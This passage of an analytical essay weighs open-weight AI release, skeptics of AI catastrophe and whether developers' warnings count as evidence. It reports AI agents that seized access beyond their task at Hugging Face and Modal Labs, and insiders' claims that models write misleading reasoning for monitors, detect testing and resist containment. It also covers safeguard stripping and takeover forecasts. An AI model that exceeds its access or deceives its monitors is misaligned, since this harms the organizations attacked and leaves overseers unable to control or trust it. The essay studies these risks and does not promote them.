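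Their first security objection is that a Chinese model may behave differently from an American one in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal, and that customers may not know they are using it once companies have adapted and renamed it. The chairmen compare this with the equipment of Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is imperfect because Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees concede substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

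Companies that build on open models also risk depending on the developers for new versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Companies could keep using the copies they have, but would fall behind if they couldn't get the next version.

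The chairmen also object that attackers can misuse open models. They write that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that an attacker reportedly used a tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to break into several large South Korean banks.

Yet Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models. The recommendations also include a standard for where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A Hudson Institute commentary likewise opposes a general ban and calls on American developers to commit to releasing new open models on a dependable schedule.

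American open models would address the worry about origin and much of the worry about dependence. They would not reduce misuse, because attackers could remove an American model's safeguards just as easily. If the American models were better than the Chinese ones, publishing them would make misuse worse. The recommendation makes most sense for models that only match what China has already released, which would give American companies an alternative without giving attackers much they don't already have.

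### When a release turns out to be a mistake

These benefits could all be real, but one bad release could still outweigh them because nobody can take it back, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. Even the signatories of the letter Microsoft published concede this, and they add that modified versions are hard to trace.

The best reply is that keeping models closed can also do permanent damage. A thief who steals weights can keep them for good, and defenders would then face an attacker with a better model than their own. A company that hosts a model may be able to see what people ask it, and a government can demand the records. A ruling party with influence over the main providers could slant the models' answers or deny its opponents service, and might use this to stay in power. Commey lists surveillance and dependency among the possible ongoing harms of central control,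 and theft or political capture among its possible one-time losses. Waiting to release a model is also irreversible if a few people use the delay to entrench themselves.

This reply's argument about theft is weak, because the possibility of theft is a better reason to guard the weights than to release them. A thief usually has reasons to keep a stolen model to himself, whereas publication gives it to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it.

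Surveillance and political misuse are more serious, but there are other ways to limit them. Several competing providers, privacy laws, independent courts and outside audits can make closed models harder to abuse, and a country can revise any of these if it fails. These safeguards would help less where a government already controls the courts and the companies. Open weights could be valuable to dissidents there if they had the hardware, but the government would have the same model and far more computers.

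Nobody has measured how likely either kind of lasting failure is. Commey's starting assumptions give open release a one-time penalty for being irreversible and give central control none, though he varies the figures in other runs. For most models, the worst likely misuse is limited, so a permanent mistake would be bearable. But anyone who wants to publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic needs to show that keeping it closed would risk a loss on the same scale.

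## The case that the danger is overstated

Some people who study AI think that a catastrophe caused by a released model is unlikely, or at least a long way off. This view is separate from the view that openness is worth the risk, and a person can hold either without the other. The skeptics also disagree about why the danger is small, and events in 2025 and 2026 have supported some of their reasons more than others.

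### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, who was also the first author of the marginal-risk test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people still in control. They present this as the median outcome and leave military AI out of their analysis.

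Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But a capable system still needs access to accounts, machines or authority before it can do much, and people can refuse that access. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power, using methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic shutoffs.

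They also expect adoption to be slow. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

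This argument is stronger for the economy than for misuse. A hospital is slow to adopt AI because a mistake could kill a patient. A criminal answers to no regulator and may lose little when an attack fails, so he can try a new model the day it comes out, though he may still lack materials or practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI.

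They would put the main defenses against misuse "downstream" of the model, where an attack would do its damage. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they think training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be unreliable. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. If these defenses are good enough, it matters much less that people can strip the safeguards from an open model. But somebody has to build these defenses first, and most of the DNA suppliers in the MIT study had no effective screening.

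Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could help settle it. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They doubt that a dangerously misaligned system would be trusted with large tasks, because organizations try systems on small ones first. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job.

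They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes bans on open weights. They think such bans would concentrate power and leave society badly exposed if someone leaked or stole a model anyway. But they admit that if their view of AI is wrong, open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course. They also support transparency rules for developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so their view gives little support to anyone who opposes all duties on developers.

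### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that human forecasters are already close to that limit.

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, far too little to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Narayanan and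 Kapoor would expect a tie if both sides have reached the limit, but a tie would also occur if AI were in the process of overtaking people. Another year or two of contests should help show which explanation is right.

Persuasion is harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that participants in one well-known evaluation stood to lose nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus, so the results were poor evidence of whether a model could talk someone into a dangerous act.

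The July 2026 attack fits their account less well. They had expected systems to earn access step by step, but OpenAI's agents took access nobody had given them, at Hugging Face and at a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Here capability led quite directly to power, because the agents were good at finding ways in.

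But Willison (2026), a software developer, relays Hugging Face's finding that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the main difference was speed. Agents can test many more routes and replace a failed one faster. The finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, because repairing those weaknesses would have stopped both human and AI attackers. The difference in speed also means that defenses built to withstand people may not stop agents.

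Narayanan's recent account of AI as a "normal" technology is more conditional than the word suggests. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it.

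Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The research organization will look for early signs of this. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The three founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defenses against AI risks. So by their own account, much of the protection their view relies on has yet to be built.

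### Yann LeCun's reasons

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He told Forlini that the recent incidents with runaway agents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done what they were asked to do. He blamed OpenAI's "sandboxes", the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

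LeCun gave more of his reasoning in Seoul on October 12, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction because present systems aren't intelligent enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, he said, they only reproduce what people already know. He expects progress to come gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could appear suddenly. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

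Software is a large exception, since the agents used software skills to break into Hugging Face. The point about fine-tuning is weak for open-weight models, because their users can undo the fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share LeCun's optimism, think refusals are unreliable even in hosted models. The comparison with jets supports controls, since an airline can't carry passengers in a jet that regulators haven't certified.

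LeCun is right that better containment would probably have prevented the July attack. But he is wrong that the agents only did as they were told, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack was outside their task. His explanation also counts against open release, since most people who download a comparable model will be no better than OpenAI at containing it.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, holds a similar view. When Cerf (2026) asked him about the attack in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with the newspaper *Libération*, Jordan blamed mainly bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. Both men reject the fear of superintelligence, but their diagnosis implies that AI companies need stricter engineering discipline than they have.

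LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which gains if investors come to think that its rivals' models are limited. It builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end, and *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was raising $1 billion for his alternative. He said much the same about AI takeover when he worked at Meta, so the new company probably isn't the reason for his opinion.

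### Forecasts of progress

LeCun's argument that AI isn't intelligent enough depends on how fast AI is improving, and most forecasters have underestimated its progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

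| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
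| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities across the board by 2030, so he has reason to welcome these results. But he also lists his own mistakes, including his estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

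These figures measure what AI can do and how much people use it, not how much harm it causes. AI could improve much faster than expected without doing more harm than expected, if defenses kept up or few people tried to misuse it. Someone who was badly wrong about mathematics tests may still be right about pandemics. Finding out whether people underestimated the harm from AI would require scoring forecasts of attacks, deaths and losses in the same way.

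The results weaken any argument for safety that relies on AI staying incapable. They do less damage to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, which the two said would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, which is what a theory of slow adoption predicts.

### The argument that doom is a distraction

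Other critics object to how talk of catastrophe affects public debate. The journalist Karl Bode wrote *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Bode argues that the press seized on software-driven extinction and ignored a deadlier problem, that the American agencies meant to protect the public no longer work. He wants reporters to look instead at companies that use automation to deny people health care or weaken organized labor.

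In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) similarly argues that the word "superintelligence" misdirects public concern and derails policy. Interviewed by Duran (2026) in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru points to the environmental damage from data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor would also give more weight to such harms, including discrimination, job losses and surveillance. Some of these critics doubt that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can distract from other news just as much.

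If they are right, we would expect governments to do less about present harms when fear of extinction rises. Sinha says safety fears have taken over the debate about once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed. That suggests legislators were still acting, but the evidence is weak because they might have done even more without the alarm. Bode's evidence is mostly about the press, which he says barely mentioned corruption or deregulation in its coverage of the September warnings.

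Whether talk of doom crowds out other subjects has no bearing on how likely doom is. Bode accepts that people will try to use AI agents to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and he thinks the alarm about the speed of automated hacking is largely genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on downstream defenses, many of which need competent public agencies to run or enforce them. If those agencies have stopped working, which is Bode's main complaint, society is less ready for a model that helps attackers, and uncontrolled release looks more dangerous.

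### Whether a quiet record is reassuring

No released model had caused a mass-casualty catastrophe by late 2026. Skeptics can fairly count this in their favor, but it is weak evidence even about existing models. If those models carried a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be an 81% chance of two years without one (0.9 × 0.9). The record is even weaker evidence about future models, which may be able to do things that no current model can.

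People who fear a takeover are mostly talking about those future models. Paul Christiano, who developed a standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, said that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he still gives about a 20% chance to an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). These are estimates of how capable AI will become, not of how likely it would then be to do great harm.

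Skeptics can answer that a warning about the next model, repeated with every model, can never be proved wrong. OpenAI's temporary withholding of GPT-2 in 2019 now looks like a false alarm, but anyone can still say that the real danger lies ahead. By contrast, the asteroid forecast was useful because astronomers knew which measurements would settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that numbers like Christiano's have no sound basis, because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

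Christiano's forecast at least has a date. Suppose someone in November 2026 thinks it equally likely that the right figure is his one in three or a skeptic's one in a hundred. If AI developers don't slow down and no such system exists a year later, that person should give Christiano's figure a probability of about 40%, down from 50%. That is a small shift, but several uneventful years should add up to a large one. Amodei's warning that agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months can also be checked this way, if the agents' tendencies stay as they were.

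Skeptics should also say what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly done so by naming recursive self-improvement and superhuman forecasting as signs that they are wrong. LeCun's belief in gradual progress would be hard to defend if a system suddenly became far more capable in many fields at once. A test of whether such models cause harm may already be under way. If Zhipu's open-weight model is about as good at building attack tools as Claude Mythos Preview, criminals have been able to download a model with that ability since September. A year without a marked rise in serious break-ins at poorly defended organizations would support the skeptics, at least on cyberattacks, while a sharp rise that investigators could trace to such models would be strong evidence against them.

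## The case for treating developers' fear as evidence

Outsiders who can't examine an unreleased model can still ask what its developers believe about it. In September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development, he wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future (quoted in Fortune, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Elon Musk, who has an AI business of his own, said that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*).

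### Who said what, and when

| Date | Who gave the warning | Named? | What it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Stanford | Yes | Whether future AI would be hard to make safe |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, on leaving Google | Yes | AI in general |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company leaders, in a statement on extinction | Yes | AI in general |
| July 2026 | 1,224 employees of AI companies, in a petition | Mostly | The speed of building |
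| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic | Yes | The race to build |
| September 2026 | Amodei, in an essay | Yes | The speed of building |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano, in lectures in Toronto | Yes | Building |
| November 2026 | More than two dozen people who spoke to Axios | No | Release, and also building |

The 2023 statement was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it did not commit its signatories to any action. They included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

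The July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", was more specific. Its signatories wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that the resulting systems could become too advanced for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, relays an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Most employees did not sign, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did.

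Developers' warnings became stronger in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Pachocki as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei then called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, specifying that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

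Christiano went further in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, lower than his one-in-three figure, which concerned only what AI would be able to do.

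Almost all of these named warnings are about building more capable AI. The specific fear that finished models are too dangerous to release comes mainly from the anonymous sources in Mills (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*. Some of those sources thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted companies to keep their best models for internal use, and others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. In milder replies, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

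Warnings against building advanced AI also support controls on its release. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous even inside the company that trains it has all the more reason to oppose uncontrolled release, although a ban on open weights wouldn't satisfy them.

### What insiders can see

Four features of these warnings could make them evidence of danger. Insiders have access to unreleased models, so they may know things outsiders don't. Some of their statements could damage their own interests, a few people risked or gave up money to speak, and several voiced concern before they had anything to sell. These last three features mainly bear on whether the speakers are sincere, and sincere people can still be mistaken.

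The people who spoke to Mills described things an outsider could not have observed. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. If those reports are accurate, an outsider who has studied only public models is working from outdated evidence.

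Public evidence supports some of these claims. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim that companies hold much stronger models no longer rests only on their word. The attack on Hugging Face confirmed that at least one company had lost control of unreleased agents. Neither event shows that a developer could not make such a model safe enough to release, and that claim relies most heavily on anonymous testimony.

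Insiders' access also supports some parts of their warnings better than others. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that models recognize when researchers are testing them and that this is now "just a daily fact" of the work. He was in a position to observe that. He also expected that pressure to race would make Anthropic cut corners later, but this was a forecast. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, after working at OpenAI, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

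Hubinger's figure is a forecast too, since it depends on models that nobody has built. Insiders may still forecast better than other people because they can see how quickly their own systems are improving. Company leaders erred only slightly in Todd's comparison of forecasts, which is some evidence that insiders forecast capabilities well, but nobody has a similar record for forecasts of catastrophe.

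### Statements against interest

People tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose by speaking, and American evidence law applies the same idea. Courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a *statement against interest*. If the speaker can't testify, a court may consider a statement so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. For example, if a man told his neighbor that he owed his brother $10,000 and then died, a court may hear the neighbor's account, because people rarely claim to owe money they don't owe.

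The comparison holds only in part for a developer who says "our product might kill people." It fits in that the statement could frighten customers, invite regulation and help a future plaintiff.

A single warning can contain both damaging and flattering claims. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), where a man admitted knowing about the cocaine police had found in his car but said it belonged to someone else. The court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker, since people often mix truth with self-serving claims. Applied to Hubinger's post, the rule adds credibility to his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system, which hurts the company, but not to his claim that Anthropic is trying its best. A statement that a model is terrifyingly powerful is harder to classify,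 because it may alarm a regulator and impress a customer at the same time.

It is also hard to tell how much people would give up under their own proposals. Amodei argues that if companies slowed down together, they could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic would lose much less in a slowdown that binds every competitor than by stopping alone. His promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic is stronger evidence that he is willing to give something up, because he made it without waiting for competitors to do the same. The evaluators are supposed to report incidents, and they could embarrass the company.

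The July petition is weaker still as a statement against interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. Their employees therefore took little risk at work by signing. Hundreds of informed people were willing to support the petition publicly, but few had to defy an employer to do so.

Company leaders can also warn about a danger while their lobbyists resist the rules that would address it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of this, saying it had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI has given up less by issuing its warnings than it appears to have.

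A separate problem is that the sources are anonymous, so readers can't check whether they have a grudge, a competing project or shares to protect. Employees may ask for anonymity because they expect their employer to punish them, which suggests that speaking is against their interest, but anonymity also protects them from that punishment. Mills had more than two dozen sources, so one person's grudge can't explain the report, though readers still have to trust the reporter's judgment about the group.

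The legal rule also applies to facts that the speaker knows personally. A man knows whether he owes his brother money, but no one knows in that sense whether AI will take over within three years. And the exception only allows a court to consider a statement, which the jury may still reject. Courts need the exception for speakers who can't be questioned, such as those who have died. Amodei and Pachocki can still answer questions, so journalists and legislators should ask them what they have seen instead of relying on how awkward the admission is.

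Even so, what other executives have said suggests that such warnings go against a company's interest. If talk of extinction reliably helped to sell AI, we would expect other companies that profit from AI to have adopted it. For years, most of them played down the danger instead. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fear of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

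### What people gave up to speak

People can easily say things they don't believe, so economists pay attention to *costly signals*, which are acts that support a statement because they would be too expensive for someone who did not believe it. The cost must be high enough to deter insincere people but not sincere ones. Suppose a sincere critic would pay up to $3 million for the freedom to warn the public, and an insincere one who only wants attention would pay up to $500,000. If speaking out costs $100,000, both will do it, and an observer can't tell them apart. If it costs $2 million, only the sincere critic will speak out. These figures are invented, and some real people might value fame at more than $2 million, so even a large sacrifice is not proof of sincerity.

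Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the clearest case. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which could have cost him $2 million, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Someone who did not care about warning the public could easily have signed, left quietly and kept the money. He risked his shares for the freedom to criticize OpenAI, so the sacrifice is closely connected to the warning.

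After the press reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had earned. Kokotajlo's refusal may have cost him little in the end, but that hardly weakens it as evidence, because he refused when the loss looked likely. In June 2024, he joined other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in demanding "a right to warn" the public, as Barrabi (2024) reported in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*. In their letter, they argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

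Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Coxon told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, but the article gives no amount. Like anyone who quits a job, Coxon gave up pay he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo risked shares he already had. The timing still suggests Coxon was sincere, because an opportunist would probably have waited two months.

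Coxon argued that he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but his resignation post is unlikely to have been an attack on a competitor, since it accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and could have lowered the value of those shares.

Hinton left Google at 75, so he gave up less of a career than Kokotajlo did. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. His departure shows that he took the subject seriously, but it is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's because he may have been ready to retire anyway.

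None of this shows how large the danger is. Alexander reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 50%, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80%. Hubinger says only that the chance is more than 10% within the next decade. Their estimates may differ partly because they use different time periods, but equally sincere people can still differ severalfold about the risk.

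### Scott Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, published the fullest defense of developers' warnings on October 15, 2026. He was answering commentators who think AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices, distract people from present harms or get smaller rivals banned. He calls all of these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be very stupid.

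His examples of outside experts are uneven. Besides a large survey of AI researchers, he relies on Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But he has just explained that Hinton quit Google after working there for a decade. Hinton has been free to criticize the industry since 2023, and he had seen more of it than most academics, but his fear did not develop outside it. Bengio, a university professor, is a much better example of an independent expert.

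Christiano is even harder to count as an outsider. Alexander lists him among people who left AI companies and then warned the public. He did leave OpenAI, where he had led alignment research, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). But he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, about a month before Alexander's essay appeared. Christiano also isn't an independent witness to Hinton's concerns, since he gave his November warning in a lecture series that Hinton hosts.

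He has been willing to criticize the company whose board he sits on. When he joined, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Speaking as a private citizen, he later told Patel that companies should pause work on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Such a pause would be expensive for the company, but he reasons that if China stole a nearly superintelligent system, the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

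Alexander writes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. If so, a desire to promote the companies can't explain the fear, but secret knowledge of unreleased models can't explain much of it either. People outside the companies must have reached the same conclusion from public evidence and arguments, which anyone can examine without trusting an insider. Alexander's claim is easier to reconcile with insiders' fear reflecting private knowledge if both groups were about equally worried until 2026, and what insiders saw that summer then made them more worried. Amodei's account of his change of mind fits this, since he says that AI began advancing drastically faster around then.

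### What Amodei said in 2013

Alexander cites a debate on October 27, 2013 as evidence that Amodei's concern came before his company. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei was a biophysicist at Stanford. He and two others met co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and other staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a transcript that it had edited and paraphrased.

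The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, confirms that Amodei was discussing the subject early and in detail. It doesn't support Alexander's claim that AI leaders were giving "the exact same warnings", because Amodei spent much of the debate doubting Yudkowsky's warnings.

Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and then, once it is powerful enough, covers the world in smiling faces. Amodei thought this would be a very strange way to build an AI, because a system that understood people well enough to make them smile would be unlikely to have such a crude goal. He suggested that an AI might need to be fairly safe to work at all, so many potentially world-ending systems would fail before they became dangerous. He also thought researchers could probably find ways to inspect an AI's plans, and that people could always shut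 it off while they were only asking it questions.

Amodei did accept some of the argument. He agreed that a powerful AI could in principle have a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An AI that planned around how people would respond to it seemed dangerous to him. When Yudkowsky imagined a system that threatened disaster if anyone turned it off, Amodei said they should turn it off anyway.

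The debate is therefore good evidence that Amodei did not invent an interest in AI safety to promote Anthropic, which he helped found in 2021, but poor evidence that he has always been as alarmed as he is now. A skeptic who becomes worried after twelve years of working on AI may be a better witness than someone who was certain from the start, because what he saw seems to have changed his mind. But Amodei's financial stake in AI grew during the same years as his fear, so the timing can't show whether the fear came from what he saw or from that stake.

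Alexander's evidence from 2017 is closer to what he needs. Amodei then worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit with no commercial product. In a podcast interview that year, he warned of a race in which companies neglected safety, and said he hoped they could learn to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, but its other two steps also involve coordination, first among companies and then among countries. It is therefore hard to dismiss coordination as an idea he came up with when Anthropic needed publicity.

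Yet Amodei did not support slowing down until recently. In his September essay, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how to control stronger ones. He compares studying control on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. Someone who only wanted a pretext for limiting competition could have used the pause proposed in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

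Altman's record is less consistent. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, with ChatGPT a worldwide success, he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct, and his long 2024 post on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. He became more reassuring as his company grew, which suggests that commercial pressure discouraged warnings. In July 2026 he was again telling reporters that developers would need to slow down as models became more capable. Either new evidence had revived his earlier fear or, as some critics believe, raising alarm now helped his business.

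## The case for discounting developers' fear

Critics of the AI companies offer five explanations for developers' warnings, none of which requires the warnings to be true. The warnings may advertise a powerful product, encourage rules that shut out competitors, or draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Developers may be sincere but have picked up their fear from one small intellectual community. Or they may not believe what they say, since their companies keep building AI.

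An explanation of this kind can't show that AI is safe. A man who sells smoke alarms has a motive to warn people about fires, and fires are still a real danger. But if he would have given the same warning however large the risk was, people learn little about the risk from hearing it.

### Danger as advertising

Talk of extinction might help to sell AI, since a model powerful enough to end the world can presumably also do a company's routine work. The computer scientist Cal Newport attacked such talk in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times essay of June 2026. He suggests that companies may want their technology to look powerful while they prepare to sell shares, or may hope to attract engineers who share the fear. The timing of such warnings can look suspicious. Bloomberg noted in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) that Anthropic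 suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development only days after filing confidentially to go public.

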